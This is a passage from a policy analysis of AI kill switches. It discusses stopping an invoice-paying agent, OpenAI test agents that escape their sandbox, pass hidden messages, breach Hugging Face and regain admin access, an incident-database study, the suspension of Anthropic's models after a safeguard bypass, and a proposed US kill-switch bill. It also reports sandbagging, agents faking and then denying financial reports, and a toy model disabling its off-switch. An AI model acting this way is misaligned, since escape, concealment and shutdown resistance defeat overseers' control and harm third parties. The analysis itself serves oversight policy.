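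Whether a switch can reach an open model probably depends on how much computing power the model needs. A cloud provider or a chip licence could still limit a model that runs only on large clusters, but not one that runs on a desktop computer. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to investigate the July attack on its systems. A commenter on the company's account of the attack claimed that four small desktop machines can run the model.

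That investigation is also an argument for leaving some copies out of a switch's reach. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't tell a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. GLM-5.2 would have kept working even if a general stop had taken the commercial models offline.

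### A payment that has already gone out

Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's invoices tells the bank to pay £40,000 to a supplier. A minute later, an employee notices that the account number is wrong and stops the agent. Gulf News points out, in a similar case, that stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. If the instruction is still in the company's own queue, staff can delete it. If the bank has accepted it but not completed it, the bank may be able to cancel it. If the money has arrived, the company must ask for it back and may not get it.

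Stopping the agent could also lead to a second payment. If it had sent the first but not yet recorded it, another program may find the invoice still marked unpaid and pay it again. Ending the agent's process might destroy the only record of what it had sent. The employee would do better to revoke the agent's permission to make payments and then suspend it, so that staff can examine what it was doing.

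In the safe state here, the agent can send nothing more, no other program will act on its earlier instructions without a person's approval, and staff know whether each payment is cancelled, pending or complete. The company may still have lost £40,000, but the loss can't grow. Freezing all outgoing payments would achieve this quickly, but it would also delay wages.

Some of this work has to be done before an emergency. Gulf News notes that an agent can be allowed to check invoices without being allowed to release money. An agent restricted in this way could not have sent the payment. Staff also need to agree in advance who can approve a restart, because an agent that resumes with transactions still unresolved may repeat the mistake.

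### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack tested most of these controls. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to a sandbox, which should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out through a shared service that supplied them with software, which they also used to leave one another messages. They looked for answers to their test and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

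OpenAI had earlier chances to stop them. Its technical report gives this chronology:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a test run whose agents are misusing the shared service. They advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Testing resumes. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
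| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a further saved copy from the same family of models. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The partial stop on 5 July removed the credentials that staff knew about and closed the route they had found, but the agents had another route within three days. An internal team had noticed the agents' messages in late May, but the leaders handling the July problem did not realise what the messages meant.

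According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems. It closed the flaws, removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents they were or which model they used. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. This was four days after the public disclosure and nine days after the first break-in.

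Hugging Face's defences had no effect outside its own network. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's systems and gained full control of a research cluster. Only OpenAI could have stopped them there, and it didn't yet know about the intrusion.

OpenAI reports that once it knew, it halted the test runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and cut the research environment's outgoing connections. By 23 July, staff had reported all work with that family of models shut down, but this was not quite true, because a copy turned up on 29 July. Shutting down the last known copy took ten days from the alert, although the model was OpenAI's own and ran on computers under its control.

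People didn't know what was running or what the agents had left behind. That explains the delay better than shutdown resistance does, because nothing in OpenAI's account of its response describes an agent defying a stop order. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that the earlier agents had stored and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the first model would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed what its agents had stored.

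A month later, the NCSC published advice that addresses the weak point in OpenAI's sandbox, which fetched its tools through a service connected to the internet. For particularly risky work, the NCSC recommends a fully disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance, according to DIGIT. Such an environment would have been less convenient, but it would have closed the route the agents took.

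OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity after its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, Gulf News reports. Like Petrie's chip, the rule stops the system unless someone has a good reason to let it continue. Under such a rule, the run on 27 June might well have ended that day if the alert had counted as severe enough.

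### Is "kill switch" the wrong metaphor?

Perez thinks the phrase misleads lawmakers by suggesting that the challenge is to engineer a reliable button. In his view, stopping a system is the work of institutions, and it depends on who has the authority and what evidence they may act on. He describes an accident in February 2026, when a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Passengers walked by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which worked as far as Perez's account shows. The man died ten days later.

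The phrase also suggests a single machine with a single plug. The Indian Express contrasts factory-floor switches with AI systems spread over many data centres, and reports, without citing a survey, that most experts consider an AI kill switch impractical. The criticism does apply to a switch for all AI, which would have to reach private copies and would also cut off services that now depend on AI.

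But a law could require only that each developer be able to halt its own service. Anthropic's withdrawal in June and OpenAI's shutdown in July show that developers can do this, although OpenAI needed several attempts. Such a law would cover the most capable models as long as their developers don't release the weights. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that a kill switch would not address every risk but would set an emergency baseline for developers to meet.

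Perez's own evidence partly supports the engineers. In his analysis of AI incidents where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them, rather than anyone with the legal authority to do so. Somebody still has to build the switch and test it under realistic conditions. A developer that offers one should also say which copies of the system it covers, because customers may otherwise assume that everything has stopped when their dashboard shows no activity.

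## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

An off-switch does nothing while the people who could press it wait for someone else to decide. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, therefore separates four questions about stopping: what people can stop (and how fast, and with what side effects), who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. The last two are easy to confuse. A rule might settle what evidence is enough by requiring operators to shut a reactor down above a certain pressure, yet still give a cleaner who hears an odd noise no way to get anyone to check the gauge.

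### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

Escalators are the simplest case. Anyone may press the red stop button, and nobody needs training to recognise the evidence, a person caught in the steps. People still sometimes fail to press the button when they should, or press it when they shouldn't. The passengers in Somerville left it alone for more than twenty minutes. But an emergency stop can also injure riders, so London fines people who use one without reasonable cause. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. The Boston-area authority ran a campaign about the buttons after the Somerville death. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

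In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. Operators have to shut the plant down in a set order, and automatic systems do this when a reading crosses a threshold engineers fixed in advance. American federal rules reserve emergency shutdown for qualified operators, so the worker who notices the danger first may have no power beyond refusing to work. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California changed its rules so that any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit may order one.

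People still have to judge what an instrument's reading means. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms signalled high pressure, but the staff took this for a familiar problem with condensation. The leak that followed killed four workers.

On a railway, stopping one train endangers the next. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail that the next train's wheels would set off. A driver who heard one had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Guards, drivers and gatekeepers all carried the charges, since any of them might be the first to see an obstruction.

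Train passengers today have an alarm, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform so that people can get out safely. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them so, and when they saw no response, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

Shutting something down can also cause harm after the shutdown succeeds. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec responded to a locomotive fire on a parked oil train and shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying the air brakes, and the engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canadian and American authorities responded with rules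 for securing stopped trains. A secured train is the railway equivalent of a system in a safe state.

### What changes with AI agents

None of the four questions has a settled answer for an AI agent. Several firms each control part of the agent, and nobody has authority over the whole. A bank or hospital may notice harm well before the model's developer does, but it can suspend only its own use and can't inspect the model. Perez contrasts this with airlines. They don't build their aircraft, but they have their own engineers and flight data, and they can rely on investigators independent of the manufacturer.

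The evidence is also less dependable than a pressure reading from a chemical reaction, because an AI system can tamper with it. In experiments that Perez cites, models deliberately failed tests of their capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and simulated financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and then denied it. A rule that calls for a stop only when the developer's tests show danger relies on a company with a commercial interest in the result and on a model that may have distorted it.

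Some harm offers no obvious moment to raise the alarm, because an agent can drift past its limits through a series of steps that each look reasonable. This drift may be easier to detect than it sounds, since in one study a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. An operator could suspend the agent on such a warning, but would have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

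Letting anyone shut down an AI agent, the way anyone can stop an escalator, would be reckless. In one documented case, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent did so, and it also deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. Perez concludes that the agent should not judge whether a stop command is valid or be able to disable the mechanism that enforces it.

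### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He developed his method on 80 of its 1,480 incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

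In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, as when a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one colliding with a small child.

Of the 241 cases that involved a stop, companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76, government agencies acted in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, was used in only 32.

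Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 of them, someone had a way to stop the harm but didn't use it. In the remaining 632, a way to stop it could have existed but didn't, because either the legal authority or the technology was missing. Which one was missing depended heavily on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
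|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, such as fraud | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal, such as biased risk scores | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, is a typical case of missing authority. Journalists and litigants documented its errors and racial skew, and the courts could easily have stopped using it, but no institution had the job of suspending it. Technology was the missing element in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras couldn't distinguish from the bright sky, killing the driver. Authority was the missing element for 87% of non-agentic systems but only 14% of agentic ones, though the agentic figure is based on only 35 incidents.

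Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and in 2025 the Grok chatbot kept raising the same political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither looks much like the sabotage that researchers have produced in the laboratory. The database includes few agents of any kind, and its median incident dates from 2024, so it can't be used to determine how common resistance will be.

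The 80% figure is not the chance that a harmful AI system goes unstopped, because a database of things that went wrong will miss many cases in which somebody pressed a switch in time and nobody wrote about it. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules he had mostly fixed in advance and his own judgement. He also re-examined 24 harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. He found no incident where a stop was impossible even in principle, but this is a weak result because he counted stops that needed technology nobody had yet built as possible.

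The finding that authority was usually what was missing has a bigger problem. Both models were instructed to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap. Perez acknowledges that no one can reliably screen such content in advance, so a reader could call many of these cases technical. This rule settled 78 cases in which the models disagreed, and when Perez reclassified them, the legal share fell from 80% to 68%. But both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 249 were technical, the legal share would be about 41%. The contrast between physical and other harms would probably still hold, but the claim that stopping AI is mainly a legal problem might not.

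### Forty sets of rules

Perez also surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's AI Act, one Californian statute, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and a Vietnamese law. Only three of the seven apply to a system while it is running. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending someone's right to use it. None of the seven fully specifies how several firms should coordinate a stop, what records they must keep, or when the system may resume. Most let the company judge whether the evidence calls for a stop. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding a model but not for halting one already in use.

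Governments still have some power. Perez left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, and some of those work quite well. California's vehicle regulator, for instance, suspended Cruise's permits after a driverless car dragged a pedestrian. His survey also doesn't cover export control, and two of Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026 under US export control powers.

Perez wants evidence from more people to count. If a company using an AI system gives credible evidence that the system should be stopped, he would require the authority to investigate and give a reasoned decision within a fixed time. He would also give outside evaluators an enforceable right to inspect models and contest the developer's findings. In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have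 committed to this, but Perez points out that the arrangement would be voluntary and rest on contracts instead of law.

### How likely must the harm be?

Suppose an alarm suggests that an agent may be about to cause a disaster. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody intervenes, H the size of the harm and C the cost of stopping. Letting the agent continue has an expected cost of p × H, while stopping it costs C whether or not the danger was real. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

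p > C / H

If stopping would cost $50 million and the disaster would cause $10 billion in harm, the expected harm exceeds the cost of stopping once the probability of disaster is above 0.5%. Someone who waited until disaster was more likely than not would accept an expected loss of up to $5 billion to save $50 million.

This rule could be right even if most stops under it were needless. If operators faced 200 alarms that each had a 0.5% chance of being real, they should expect about 199 needless stops and one that prevented a disaster. The 200 stops would together cost $10 billion, the same as the disaster. A needless stop is therefore poor evidence that the decision was wrong. Unfortunately, needless stops anger customers, so people notice them more than they notice a disaster that was prevented.

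The threshold depends on the cost of stopping the agent and the chance that a stop would prevent the harm. If stopping the agent also shut down a water supply, raising C to $1 billion, the threshold would be 10%. If a stop had only an even chance of preventing the harm, perhaps because copies were running elsewhere, the original 0.5% would double to 1%. A short pause can justify a lower threshold. Suppose the $50 million covers ten days offline at $5 million a day, and one day is enough to find out whether the alarm is real. The threshold for a one-day pause is then about 0.05%. This reasoning supports OpenAI's rule of pausing after its most severe alerts unless staff can quickly show them to be false.

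The threshold depends on who calculates it. A developer bears most of the cost of stopping but perhaps little of the harm to others. If it expected to pay only $100 million of the $10 billion, its threshold would be 50%, a hundred times too high. A regulator has the opposite bias if the public blames it for disasters and it loses nothing when a useful service goes offline. These biases are a reason to separate the power to order a stop from the power to review the order.

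In March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, regulators grounded the model within days, before anyone had established the cause. China acted first, Europe followed a day later, and the United States a day after that. The planes flew again only after Boeing and the airlines had made specified repairs. A low threshold of evidence seems sensible in this case, since another crash could have killed hundreds of people.

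After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, by contrast, a US court blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government issued a similar ban anyway. Perez cites one estimate that about 60,000 jobs were lost. A broad stop can do great harm, and officials who leave that harm out of C will stop things too often.

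The rule is hard to apply to unprecedented events because nobody knows p for them. In the first example, the right decision depends on whether p is 0.1% or 1%, and few people could tell these apart. The rule still helps show what the parties to a dispute disagree about.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the first publicly available model in the company's Mythos class and was built to carry out long tasks as an agent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under a programme run with the government. In Fable 5, software filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

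Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. According to an Axios headline from the following day, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

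Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it could comply with the order only by disabling both models for everyone, though the order did not require it to cut off Americans. Its other models stayed online. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would make the next stop narrower, but every user would have to prove their nationality beforehand, even if no further order came.

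Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. It argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models offered comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Perez notes that the government has still not published the directive or stated its legal basis. An executive order on advanced AI, signed a week earlier, stated that it did not authorise compulsory approval of new models.

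To restore access to the models, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the bypass, and the government validated it. According to a notice in Claude's standing instructions, reproduced by Willison (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, ending a 19-day suspension.

Anthropic could stop customer access within hours, but not for foreign nationals alone. The government gave the order under a power designed to control exports, and a private company carried it out. The evidence was a demonstrated way around the safeguards, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether that was enough. The government's view prevailed at first, although Anthropic knew the model better. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake, so its technical judgement wasn't disinterested. Independent experts had no formal role and could not examine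 the order.

Anthropic's point about comparable models affects the threshold, because H should include only the harm that the stop would prevent. If an attacker could do the same damage with another public model, suspending Fable 5 would achieve little and would need much stronger evidence. The stop also weakened security by taking Mythos 5 away from the defenders using it. However, officials may have known of a danger that they couldn't disclose. Because neither p nor H is public, outsiders can't say whether the suspension was justified.

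Perez's proposal for emergency orders would fix some of this. He would require each order to state its reasons, limit disruption to other users, expire after a short period unless renewed, and specify what the company must do before it can resume. The company could also get a prompt review. Under these rules, the government could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to explain itself sooner.

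### An AI with moral standing

Stopping an AI system can harm people, and if some future system had interests of its own, stopping it might also wrong the system. Bengio objects to giving AI systems rights because he fears that people would then not be allowed to shut them down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) lists him among four prominent opponents of AI rights, with Suleyman, the historian Yuval Harari and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

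Alexander and Simon reply that the objection fails to distinguish deleting an AI system from suspending it. They suppose that American law recognised some AI systems as natural persons, the legal status human beings have, with something like an absolute right to continued existence. Courts would still have to weigh that right against people's right to protection from catastrophic harm, as they do when human rights conflict. Permanently deleting such a system might then be unlawful, but suspending it while storing its weights and current state would not end its existence. They conclude that the law would permit suspension in almost every case that matters for safety, subject to periodic or continual review.

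They don't propose rights for today's language models, which they think lack the usual qualifications of sentience and self-government. They also don't recommend building systems that would qualify. They accept that banning such systems may be the best plan and offer their own proposal as a fallback.

This is a good answer to the literal claim that rights would rule out an off-switch. A right to due process could still make the switch too slow if a hearing had to come first, because an agent can do damage in seconds. The law would need to allow immediate suspension, with a hearing afterwards. This is normal in safety regulation. For example, the American order grounding the 737 MAX took effect without a court's approval.

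In harder cases, suspension isn't enough. If reviewers never find a system safe to restart, it stays in storage forever, which differs little from deletion. Storage also preserves the weights of a dangerous model, which somebody might steal. When theft is the main fear, deletion is safer, but rights for AI systems might forbid it. Bengio's worry is therefore still partly justified in a small number of cases, which could include the most dangerous ones.

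Alexander and Simon also suggest that giving AI systems rights could make them easier to shut down, an argument they develop in a companion paper. Switching off a system that is treated as an object takes less paperwork, but an advanced system may be less inclined to cooperate if it expects its owners to delete it whenever they choose. They add that most security professionals would rather bring in a cooperative suspect than defuse a minefield.

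The earlier shutdown example gives this some support. The system scored 100 for finishing its task, faced a 20% chance of shutdown and lost 5 points by disabling the switch, so it disabled the switch. If it could count on a restart after any shutdown and would score 90 for finishing late, it would leave the switch alone, because that would average 98 points and disabling it 95. This works only if the task can wait and the system believes it will be restarted. Operators could also adopt a restart policy without making systems legal persons, so the argument for rights depends on whether a system would trust a legal guarantee more than its operator's word.

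## Laws and bills that would require an off-switch

When the US government wanted Claude Fable 5 suspended, it used an export-control power because Congress had never created a power to stop AI models. Congress still hadn't done so in December 2026, but a bill to create one was before the House of Representatives, and California was considering a similar power. Laws already in force elsewhere mostly deal with particular uses of AI.

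| Instrument | Who is covered | What must be possible | Who decides on a stop | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and users of "high-risk" systems | Halting the system in a safe state | The person overseeing it, or the organisation using it | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | In force, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
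| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI companies, with extra duties for "high-impact" systems | Human supervision of high-impact systems | The science ministry, after a violation | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | A prompt "full shutdown" | The developer | 10% of the cost of training, 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed in September 2024 |
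| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from such models | Stopping the model, or cutting off some or all users | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security | $20 million a day | Introduced; no vote |
| California's November report | Developers of large AI systems | A shutdown they have shown to work | State officials | None yet | Recommendation only |

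### Stop buttons for particular uses

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop button. Under Article 14(4)(e), the maker of a high-risk system must enable the person overseeing it to bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants, assessing borrowers, and serving as a safety component in products such as lifts.

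Article 26(5) applies to the organisation using the system. If a bank has reason to think that its loan-scoring system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system, even without an official order, and inform the maker and the authorities. This deals with a common failure in Perez's incidents, where someone could have stopped a system but had no duty to do so.

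Neither article applies yet. Most duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the duties won't cover a general-purpose coding agent just because it is powerful. Separate rules for general-purpose models allow the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine developers that don't comply.

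The Commission can only act on dangers it knows about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty to report incidents has important gaps. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what companies must report.

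South Korea's AI Basic Act requires human supervision of AI systems in sensitive areas such as health care and lending. The country's science ministry can order a company to stop or correct certain violations of the Act, but this power would be of little use against a dangerous model whose developer had followed the rules. The fine for ignoring an order is also far too small to deter a frontier developer.

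### The bill Newsom vetoed

California's legislature passed a much broader requirement in 2024. SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them, so it excluded copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

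SB 1047 would have left the decision to shut down with the developer, who would have had to describe in advance the conditions that would lead to a shutdown. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. According to LegiPlex, a service that tracks legislation, the bill would also have required a yearly outside audit from 2026. The state's attorney general could have taken violators to court but could not have shut a model down directly.

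Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In a passage reproduced by the California State Assembly, he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". According to R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction*, he complained that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whatever its use. He also argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

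The last objection is a good reason not to claim that such a law would make AI safe. It is a weaker reason not to require an off-switch for large models, because a switch for one model doesn't make another more dangerous. Newsom's demand for evidence was more reasonable in 2024, before agents had broken out of a developer's test and attacked another company. The state then adopted a narrower law, SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency.

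### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to have an off-switch and would allow the federal government to order its use. The details below come from the sponsors' text of 13 July.

The bill applies to a company that operates a covered AI system, offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

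The revenue condition could delay coverage of new models. Suppose a company releases a model in June 2027 that earns $2 billion by December. If the threshold applies to each model separately, the law would not cover the company for that model until 2028, because the model earned nothing in 2026. If the threshold applies to all the company's expensive models together, income from older ones could bring the company under the law at once. The wording allows either reading, although the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the law's enactment and every year after that.

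The Secretary would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop a model from producing output;
- end all user access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose certain risks;
- shut the model down.

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), adds throttling to this list. But the bill only tells the Secretary to consider requiring throttling and other intermediate steps, such as disabling one capability or moving essential work to a backup system or an earlier model. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. If a hospital's software depended on a model, for example, switching to an older one might be much safer than a full stop.

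#### When the government could order a stop

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds of covered incident, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
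- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Three of these set no minimum level of harm. A customer-service agent that concealed a trivial action from its monitor could count, as could one that pursued an unintended but harmless goal. But an agent that simply keeps working after a stop request, as many did in *ShutdownMod*, may not count as interfering with anything. The bill covers a wide range of misbehaviour but, as the Fable 5 case below shows, few of the dangers that arise without it.

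The main restraint is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Preserving the weights lets investigators examine the model. The Secretary must then verify that the company complied, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress on the reasons for the order.

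A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking the Secretary to reconsider doesn't suspend the order, which is sensible if the danger is real. But the bill sets no standard of evidence, no expiry date and no conditions for restarting the model, so a company could comply and still not know how to get its service back.

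A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain the required controls and up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order, in each case after notice and a hearing. Minor violations don't count if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. Even $20 million a day might be too low for the largest companies. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in more than $20 million a day, so it would lose less by paying the fine than by giving up that revenue. The government would therefore probably depend on the attorney general's power to seek a court order, which a company could not treat as an expense.

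The bill does not require anyone to check the switch before an emergency. The audit comes only after a company confirms that it has carried out an order. A company could therefore discover only during an emergency that its shutdown procedure misses some copies.

### Would it have covered the incidents of summer 2026?

Lieu and Moran say the bill addresses the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face and the suspension of Anthropic's models, but its text fits both incidents badly. The text is dated the day the Hugging Face attack ended, three days before Hugging Face disclosed it, so the drafters are very unlikely to have written it with that attack in mind.

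The Hugging Face attack grew out of a test of hacking ability, and the bill excludes incidents within "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could reply that breaking into another company was never part of the test. It could add that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole run qualified as that.

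The bill also may not cover unreleased models. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The bill defines a covered company by reference to technology offered to third parties. This could mean that once a company qualifies through a public model, the duties extend to all its expensive models, including unreleased ones, or that the law excludes models only employees can use. SB 1047 avoided this problem by including training in its definition of a full shutdown.

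If a court read both passages broadly, the attack would probably qualify as a loss-of-control scenario. The agents bypassed restrictions that OpenAI had not authorised them to change. But no order could have come until someone connected the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI, a week after the attack ended. The bill's separate reporting duty would have given OpenAI 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it. A prompt order might still have helped with the saved copy that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July, because the Secretary would have had to check the company's claim that it had shut everything down.

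The Fable 5 case fits even less well, because officials were worried about a way around the model's safeguards, not about anything the model had done on its own. Unless officials knew of something they have not disclosed, no covered incident had occurred, so the Secretary could not have used the emergency power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, says it would let the government act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". That phrase resembles the framework the Secretary must consider when writing rules for companies, but the Secretary can issue orders only after an incident has happened.

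Congress could fix most of this by counting any test whose effects reach outside systems, covering models in internal use, and allowing short suspensions when there is strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe. It is harder to say whether the government should be able to suspend a model merely because users can misuse it, since they can misuse nearly every capable model to some extent.

### The argument in Washington

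President Trump argues that new guardrails are unnecessary and would help China. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley* (2026) quotes him saying that the United States already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies. The Fable 5 order partly supports him, because it took two models offline on the day it arrived. It also shows the drawback of using a power meant for another field, since an order about foreign nationals also cut off Americans. Lieu calls the order an awkward use of export law and wants a clear authority and process instead.

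Moran responds to the worry about competition by saying that AI will and should keep advancing, provided that people keep the ability to control it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, goes further, saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects companies with good controls to ship products faster and win customers in riskier markets. This is plausible for a bank choosing an AI agent to move money, but if good controls always paid for themselves, companies would need less encouragement to build them. A better reply to Trump is that maintaining a switch should cost little compared with training a frontier model. His warning about China has more force against a long compulsory shutdown, which could cost a great deal.

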